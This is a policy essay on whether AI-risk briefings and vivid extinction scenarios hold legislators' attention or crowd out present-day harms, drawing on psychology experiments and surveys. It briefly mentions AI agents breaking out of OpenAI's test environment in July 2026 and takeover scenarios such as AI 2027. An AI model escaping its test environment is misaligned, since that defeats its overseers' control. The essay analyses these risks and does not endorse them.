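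Live contact is another plausible reason, because the mayors and Zelizer's legislators could ask questions. But the evidence for it is mixed. SCOPE's emails had some effect, although they also led to conversations. In Zelizer's study, the officemates of briefed legislators changed their positions on a bill without being briefed on it themselves. An experiment that gave some politicians a talk and others the same material on paper would show how much the talk adds.

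Self-selection affects how far the results apply to other people. The Brazilian estimate covers only mayors who chose a session on tax research over networking or another talk, and those who stayed away might have responded less. MPs who accept a meeting about AI probably self-select too, especially when they can look up the organisation's views beforehand.

### How far does a tax letter resemble AI risk?

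Some responses to AI risk are similar to a reminder letter. A council leader briefed on voice-cloning fraud could write to elderly residents and suggest that they agree a password with their families. That would cost little, offend almost nobody and need no new law. If the council already sends an annual mailing, the warning could stay in it for years after the leader has forgotten the briefing.

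Loss of control of AI is very different, because a backbencher cannot reduce the risk by sending a letter, and no earlier trials show how much a particular measure would reduce it. The measures that might help would impose costs on powerful companies, and she would probably never see clear proof that they had worked, because success would mean that nothing happened. The Brazilian mayors wanted more tax revenue before anyone briefed them, whereas few MPs start out with a comparable interest in how laboratories test their models.

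An MP could still sign a statement or cosponsor a bill, and Zelizer's result is a better guide to such steps than the Brazilian one. It suggests that a briefing might raise the share who sign by about five percentage points. Even that could be too high for AI, because AI companies lobby heavily and an MP may hear the opposite case the following week. In the legislature Zelizer studied, 579 registered lobbyists represented 737 groups, but none of those groups spoke for veterans, so his reports may have been nearly the only information some legislators had. But AI is in the news far more than veterans' bills are, which gives an MP more reminders of what she heard.

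AI also changes faster than tax collection. A reminder letter that worked in 2016 will probably work in 2018, so a municipality can keep sending it without rethinking it. But a safety test written for 2024 models may miss the main dangers of models released in 2026. To update the test, officials have to know why it exists and what it was supposed to detect, so retaining an AI policy may not be enough if everyone in government has forgotten the reasoning behind it.

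### When the person who heard the briefing leaves

Politicians also take knowledge with them when they leave office. More than half of the MPs elected in the UK in July 2024 had never sat in the House of Commons before. The UK had three technology secretaries between February 2023 and September 2025, not counting temporary leave cover. In Brazil, only about 16% of the mayors in the tax experiment were starting a second consecutive term. Anything the other mayors' predecessors had learned would have been lost unless officials had kept it.

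There is some evidence that briefings meant for politicians also inform officials. In the Brazilian experiment, tax officials' estimates moved 1.5 points closer to the figure from the session, although the session was meant for mayors. The mayors' estimates moved by 1.2 points, but that change is less certain. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the printed summary made the information easier to pass on. The interviews took place about halfway through the mayors' terms, so the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge or the letters lasted after a change of mayor.

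A committee can also preserve knowledge. The state Zelizer studied abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. The typical member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the last assembly with the committee and 4.7% in the first without it. In the upper house, the figure fell from 15.9% to 10.5%. Cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way.

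Zelizer argues that legislators became more reluctant to support veterans' bills because they knew less about them once the committee had gone. That is plausible, but the state's veterans department also credited the committee with helping to win support for bills, and the loss of that encouragement could explain the change too. So could the election that took place between the two assemblies. The case covers only one committee in one state, so it suggests rather than proves that expertise can weaken quickly when nobody has the job of maintaining it.

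Some governments and parliaments have permanent bodies that could play this role for AI. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings on scientific subjects, and its staff stay on when MPs lose their seats. There is demand for such bodies elsewhere too. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research* reports that everyone interviewed considered independent research agencies the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into health policy. But this was their opinion, and people who find an agency helpful may overestimate how much it changes the law.

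These bodies last only as long as politicians pay for them. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new majority stopped funding it. Its reports are still available, but its staff can no longer explain them to members or point out which parts are out of date.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, tests advanced models and employs technical specialists who can brief successive ministers. The government therefore has a source of knowledge that does not depend on any one politician. But ministers can still redirect the institute's work. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. After such a change, officials might still remember everything they had learned about a risk but have less time to work on it.

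A risk register works differently, because officials have to review each entry whenever they update it, even if nothing has gone wrong since. But an entry can stay on the register for years without anyone acting on it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, gives policymakers a similar reminder. A new minister does not need to remember last year's edition or to have been in politics when it appeared. The House of Lords Library used the report to explain loss of control to peers, which shows that its contents can reach legislators through staff who know about the report. This example does not show whether any of those peers would have thought about loss of control again without a scheduled debate.

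## Do vivid extinction scenarios hold attention better than other risks?

If a risk is frightening enough, policymakers might think of it again without being prompted by a scheduled debate or a new edition of a report. Among AI risks, extinction seems the most likely to have this effect. Legal scholars and psychologists have explained why a dramatic danger could hold people's attention, but experiments on vivid messages have mostly found small effects. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, and little of it concerns AI.

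### Why a frightening outcome might stick

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they played people recorded lists of names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. About four in five listeners wrongly thought the famous group was larger.

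Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because people have met more examples of common things. It fails when fame, drama or a recent news story makes an example easy to recall. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade.

An MP who has just watched a film about a rogue AI could judge extinction to be more likely because the scenario comes to mind easily, an effect known as availability. But there has never been a real case for her to recall. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, mention an argument that people who rely on availability neglect new kinds of risk for this reason.

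Sunstein argues that people frightened by a danger concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be cautious, but if she would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss, she is ignoring a hundredfold difference in risk.

Sunstein relies partly on experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. In one of them, students said what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median price for avoiding the penalty was $1 when it had a 1% chance of happening and $18 when it had a 99% chance. For the shock, the median was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. If legislators react to extinction as these students did to the shock, an adviser will gain little by arguing that its probability is 10%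 rather than 1%.

Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability still affect people, and that they pay more attention to probability when they can see a precaution's drawbacks. They may also neglect probability by treating a real risk as zero. He makes an exception for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, where it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Extinction from AI may be close to such a case, because experts' estimates differ so widely. But a minister who fears that a hostile state will build the technology first faces a terrible worst case whether she restricts AI or not.

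Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a few people's alarm can spread through a country. A striking event gets some people talking about a danger. In an informational cascade, others who know little about the danger assume these people have good reasons and adopt their belief. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or play along because they want approval. As more people talk about the danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people speak up. Activists sometimes start this process deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such activists can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

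Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and newspapers began to report residents' fears. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door in 1978 to organise protests. To stay in the news, she and her neighbours later decided to take two coffins, one for a child and one for an adult, to the state capitol. Anyone who questioned the alarming health studies risked fierce criticism. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Americans still ranked hazardous waste as their top environmental problem in 1987.

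A vivid fear can last for years, especially when a law and a budget keep attention on it. Kuran and Sunstein think the fear about Love Canal was largely misplaced, because follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. However, the Environmental Protection Agency had started drafting a law before the panic, so Love Canal helped to pass an existing proposal. Kuran and Sunstein also chose three scares that spread as their detailed cases, and they admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' own reliance on availability.

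The surge in Congress in September 2026 looks like a cascade, but members' public statements cannot show whether they were learning from each other or only wanted to avoid looking complacent. Anonymous surveys before and after the surge could have helped distinguish the two, because members' private estimates of the risk should have risen only if they were learning from each other. Nobody appears to have conducted such surveys.

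### What experiments on vividness have found

Psychologists usually call information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete, easy to picture and close to the audience in time or space. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of whether vividness changes people's judgments. They concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, 2016). In 1988 Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues found that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than less vivid ones, but that the vivid messages did not change their attitudes more. An advocate who makes the same mistake will overestimate the effect of a dramatic opening.

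Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a plainer one, such as a photograph with a diagram, or a personal testimony with neutral information. On average, vividness improved people's attitudes towards the message's recommendation by 0.31 standard deviations and their intention to act on it by 0.39.

With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen person who received the vivid message will have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.17, which lowers the 59% to about 55%, and the effect on intentions fell to 0.22.

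Even these figures may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the numbers needed for the analysis. The individual effects ranged from −0.46, where vividness backfired, to 2.22. About 81% of the experiments used students, and most concerned products or health. Vividness improved attitudes less when the topic was negative, so it may help less with descriptions of human extinction. It had a larger effect on the intentions of older participants, who are closer in age to most legislators, but only six studies allowed that comparison.

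These experiments measured persuasion rather than attention. An MP might keep thinking about a scenario for months without changing her mind. The memory research is more favourable to vivid scenarios, but McDaniel and Einstein's *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid* found that people recalled bizarre images better than ordinary ones only when the list contained both. An adviser who describes every AI risk as an apocalypse would lose this advantage.

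### When vivid detail helps and when it distracts

Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, propose that vivid detail helps people process a message when it fits the message's theme and hinders them when it doesn't. If an adviser wants an MP to understand loss of control, the story of the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 fits the theme. A description of robots marching on Westminster might be more exciting, but it could distract the MP with questions about where the robots came from. Blondé and Girandola found no sign of this pattern across 31 experiments, but their test was rough because they had to classify other researchers' materials as fitting or not.

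In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) offer a different explanation for the mixed results. They argue that vivid detail makes people think of more related information, and that its effect depends on whether that information is favourable to the message. If favourable and unfavourable thoughts balance, vividness has no effect. The same two-paragraph takeover scenario might alarm an MP who is reminded of July's break-in but amuse one who is reminded of *The Terminator*.

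Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second outcome cannot be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion presumably gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension that they had not thought of.

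If a detailed story about AI has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step plausible may think it much more likely than that. The total risk of the story's outcome would still be higher than 17%, because the same outcome could also happen in other ways.

### Is extinction vivid at all?

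Extinction is emotionally striking, and screenwriters have made it easy to picture. But it has no date or agreed mechanism, and Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, describe it as "unprecedented, abstract, vast, and extremely uncertain". The passive path to loss of control, on which people gradually stop supervising AI systems properly, is especially hard to dramatise.

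Extinction scenarios also lack an identifiable victim, whereas Love Canal had named residents whose children were sick. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about one girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 to a hunger charity, those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. A larger replication published in 2023 did not find this effect, so it may be weak or unreliable.

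Large numbers may dull people's reactions as well. In a 1997 study, Slovic and other colleagues described programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in refugee camps of different sizes. People saw less benefit when 250,000 refugees were at risk than when 11,000 were. If people react to extinction in the same way, eight billion deaths may alarm them little more than one billion.

Schubert and colleagues studied whether people see extinction as a different kind of disaster. They asked members of the British and US public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%, or the reverse. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

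| Version of the question | British public: step to 100% is worse | US public: step to 100% is worse |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

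The majority's answer to the first version makes sense if one counts deaths, since with 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion. People who think the second step is worse usually care about the later generations who would never exist. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most participants focused on the immediate deaths and did not think much about the distant future unless prompted.

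A vivid scenario may therefore hide what sets extinction apart, which is the loss of all future generations. That loss is much harder to show in a film than people dying, which would also happen in a disaster that left a fifth of humanity alive. In the experiment, a short written reminder about the long term doubled the share of people who treated extinction as a special case. However, Schubert and colleagues measured moral judgments rather than attention, and did not ask about AI specifically.

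People's concern about extinction also depends on what they weigh it against. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. They disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue.

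Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In the first, some participants considered a risk to a city of a million people before considering extinction. This lowered the probability at which they thought extinction should come first, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. In the second, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants. Neither exercise detectably changed how participants ranked extinction against other issues.

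This resembles the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes, except that extinction came in the middle of the list rather than at the top. Participants may also have cared more about people who need help now, or doubted that anyone knows how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, and ran the surveys between 2022 and 2024, well before the alarm of September 2026.

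### Did films and stories change leaders' minds?

Advocates of vivid scenarios can point to Ronald Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He watched it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood but weak evidence that it led to the treaty. In March 1983, before he saw the film, he had already talked about making nuclear weapons obsolete. That autumn he also received a sobering briefing on US plans for nuclear war, and he later learned that a NATO exercise had frightened Soviet leaders. The United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany within days of the broadcast. The treaty also required a willing Soviet leader, and Mikhail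 Gorbachev did not take power until 1985.

Bill Clinton's case is somewhat stronger. The New York Times reported in 1998 that he had read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and had asked officials how plausible it was. He met a group of scientists that April, and in May he announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines. The novel seems to have prompted his question, which experts then answered. But a Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme the same year, and Clinton had already signed a directive on terrorism that covered such weapons. The novel may have hastened a policy he would have adopted anyway.

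At Camp David in 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI threatens the world. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, but his staff were already drafting an order in July, the month the film opened, and he had met the heads of AI companies in May. The AP also reported that he had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning, so present-day harms had made an impression on him too.

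JD Vance, the US vice president, told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published a month earlier by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Two months later the administration published a plan that emphasised faster development and fewer rules. Vance had evidently noticed the scenario, but no change of policy can be traced to it.

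No one can say what the leader in any of the four cases would have done without the story. People also repeat these examples because something important followed, and nobody keeps a list of the presidents and ministers who watched a frightening film and did nothing. Aides also have a reason to mention a film, because it makes a better anecdote than months of meetings between departments.

### A talk at Harvard

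*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, taken immediately before and after they heard the case for extinction risk from AI. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

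About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. If each answer is counted as the middle of its range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

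Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise, and ended at 96%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and they were mostly professionals, students and retired people rather than policymakers.

People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 self-described experts, nobody raised an estimate and 2 lowered theirs. The arguments may mainly affect newcomers. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before.

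The survey had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates out of politeness, or because an hour in a room with worried people made extinction more salient, regardless of what Soares said. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure, and as the moderator and the speaker they had an obvious interest in the result. To isolate the effect of vividness, they would have needed to assign people at random to a vivid talk or a dry one with the same arguments. To find out whether extinction holds attention better than other risks, they would also have needed a talk on another risk, such as fraud, and a follow-up survey months later. They can't ask their audience whether the change lasted, because the survey was anonymous.

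## Does talk of extinction push other AI risks out of mind?

Critics say that because political attention is limited, talk of extinction, the most dramatic AI risk, distracts from harms people already suffer, such as fraud and biased decisions. Others think that a focus on present-day harms distracts from catastrophic risks. Researchers have tested such claims mainly on members of the public, and more often with climate change and COVID-19 than with AI.

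### The charge and the opposite complaint

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes one of the strongest versions of the charge. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. He writes that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies pointed to a harm that had not happened. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of extinction, he argues, made those problems look small and implied that only the makers of AI could control it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary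 rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril suspects that politicians found the message "more relatable than statistical biases".

Researchers in AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present-day harms, had made similar complaints in 2023. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records another complaint, that people worried about extinction are better at recruiting students and getting allies into influential positions.

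Some policymakers agree with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee thought a catastrophe less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation, but did not rule it out.

Kayser-Bril's evidence about von der Leyen is weaker than it looks. He writes that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after the speech, but the Commission's main proposal to delay parts of it came in November 2025, more than two years later. The Commission justified the delay mostly as a way to simplify rules and help European companies compete. Not all AI companies emphasised extinction risk, either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the critics' argument in November 2023,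 when he warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". And even if some executives wanted to distract politicians, they may not have succeeded.

People who fear loss of control make the opposite complaint, which Bristow and colleagues summarise as a worry that dealing only with biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. An official who spends a year on labels for deepfakes has less time to ask whether anyone could shut down a dangerous model. Some people who fear loss of control also think that associating AI safety with bias has made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration.

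Much of this dispute is about how large the risks are. Bristow and colleagues note that one side considers uncontrollable AI a serious possibility and the other considers it negligible. Suppose a minister moves two advisers from algorithmic bias to loss of control. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible will call this a distraction, while someone who puts its chance at 10% may call it overdue. Evidence can show whether attention moves from one risk to the other, but it can't show whether that move is justified.

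### Two models of worry

In the first model, the total amount of concern is fixed, which Elke Weber (2006) calls a "finite pool of worry" in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. If an MP has 10 units of worry, with 6 on fraud and 4 on bias, a new worry about extinction that takes 3 units leaves 7 for the other two.

In the second model, worry about one risk increases worry about others. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of a death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. The report raised their estimates even for unrelated causes, apparently because it had put them in a bad mood. Psychologists call this affect generalisation. On this model, an MP alarmed by a talk on extinction should become more worried about fraud too.

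Weber supports the idea of a fixed pool of worry with an experiment on Argentine farmers. The farmers considered two versions of a farming decision, the second of which included a forecast of bad weather. For each version, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, their costs and crop prices. In the second version, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, although the political situation was the same. In both versions, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of about −0.5. But this pattern could arise without a fixed pool, because farmers face different risks. One with dry land and low taxes, for example, has good reason to worry more about rain than about politics.

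Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger feel relieved and take no more. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming typically changed how they grew crops, changed how they sold them, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one. An MP who signs a statement about extinction might likewise feel that she has dealt with AI and ignore a bill on voice cloning, even if she worries about fraud as much as before. Applying the bias to MPs is speculative, since the evidence comes from farming and medicine.

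### What COVID-19 did to concern about climate change

The pandemic was a much larger test of the two models, because it gave almost everyone a new worry within weeks. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys, tweets and news articles to track worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who proposed the finite pool of worry hypothesis, is a co-author.

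*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), a poster with preliminary results, reported that as tweets and news about COVID-19 increased, those about climate change and terrorism decreased, but those about the economy and unemployment increased too. This is likely because the pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about it were often also about jobs. Deepfakes and extinction could be connected in the same way, because legislators at a hearing on extinction may also ask AI companies about deepfakes. But a legislator who thinks of extinction as a defence matter and deepfakes as a policing matter might not connect them.

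British evidence shows the same gap between worry and attention. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell 56%, from 0.145% to 0.064%. In the United States, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that sharing of climate content on Facebook fell 80% during spring 2020. Sharing briefly recovered that autumn, during record wildfires.

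However, concern about climate change may have been unusually stable. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over the previous decade, whereas few people have worried about biased algorithms for that long.

The format of the question also matters. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco, Romano and Sotis, 2023) analysed surveys from 31 European countries in which people named at most two important issues they were facing. Someone who had named the environment and crime had to drop one of them to add the cost of living, so the question forced some competition between concerns. The paper found that growing concern about the economy often pushed down concern about the environment, but growing concern about the environment often went with growing concern about the economy. Two risks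 can therefore affect each other unequally, and an experiment that tests only one direction may miss a different effect in the other.

The two-answer limit weakens the survey as a study of worry but makes it more like a legislature's agenda, where adding one subject often means dropping another. Competing concerns may also affect support for policies differently than they affect worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. It also cites a German experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action.

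### Three experiments with AI headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 were members of the public who took part online, and nobody took part twice.

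In each experiment, three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about existential risks, such as AI escaping human control with catastrophic results, another only about immediate risks, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

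Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. In the second, they instead judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Participants in the third experiment made all three judgements.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could explain a result, corrected for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction they could expect three or four to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

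| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–10) | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
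| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible but did not consistently make immediate risks seem less plausible. Most of the changes for immediate risks are small increases, which fits the idea that worry about one risk spreads to others better than it fits the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. However, only one of those increases is clearly distinguishable from chance.

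The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for the critics. It narrowly misses statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted P value in the third experiment (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true change there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. That rules out a large distraction effect in this setting, but not a slight one.

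Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about whether talk of extinction distracts from other AI risks. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, announced the results under the title *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The ratings support a narrower claim. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate risks were much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. They did not rate how worried they were, and someone can think a harm is almost certain without worrying about it.

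These ratings also did not measure attention, which the pandemic reduced and whose loss concerns critics such as Whittaker and Buolamwini. Each participant saw every question on the screen, so nobody had to remember that biased decisions exist. A legislator planning her month has no such reminder, so she might not think of bias between briefings on extinction, even if she still rated it as highly when a pollster asked.

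Participants also saw only five headlines, on one occasion, and could give every risk a high score. The first two experiments also had participants rank the risks, which forced them to choose, but the article gives effect sizes only for the separate ratings. Months of alarming news, or a long meeting with someone the listener trusts, might have a different effect.

The opposite complaint, that talk of immediate risks distracts people from extinction, needs its own test because two worries can affect each other unequally. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so researchers could check whether existential risks seemed less plausible to the group that read only about immediate risks.

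### When time and money are limited

Legislators can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but hearing time, staff time and grants are limited. Even so, a hearing on extinction could replace one on an unrelated subject, such as fishing quotas, rather than one on AI bias.

Suppose a committee holds 40 hearings a year, including four on AI, all about present-day harms. After a surge of alarm, it holds eight on AI, three about extinction and five about present-day harms. The share of AI hearings about present-day harms has fallen from 100% to 63%, although their number has risen from four to five. Critics can therefore say that extinction has taken over much of the debate, while their opponents can say that nothing was lost. If the committee still holds 40 hearings in total, the four extra AI hearings have replaced hearings on other subjects, such as farming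 or transport.

In late 2023 an AI governance analyst who leans towards the side worried about extinction posted an attempt to find out whether talk of extinction had drawn attention away from other AI risks. The post covered policies, online searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmental campaigns. The strongest example was the executive order that President Biden signed that October, which followed months of publicity about extinction but dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference.

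The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present-day harms. That may be true, but a summit gets far more attention from heads of government than those processes do.

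Grants to organisations that work on present-day harms grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present-day harms but gave no timetable.

The search data were mixed. In the analyst's statistical model, more interest in extinction went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most other effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and the other topics. If authors sued an AI company in the same week that a scientist warned about extinction, the coincidence could appear in the model as an effect.

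None of this evidence rules out the possibility that talk of extinction held back grants and bills on present-day harms. They could have grown anyway, because the release of ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI. The Ford Foundation might have given the League $2 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. The analysis also ended within months of the surge, and foundations often take that long to decide on a grant.

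*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the claim that talk of extinction distracts from other AI risks is largely unsupported, but it relies partly on the same post. It also points to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes in 2024. That September he vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models, so bills on present-day harms fared better there than the one on catastrophe.

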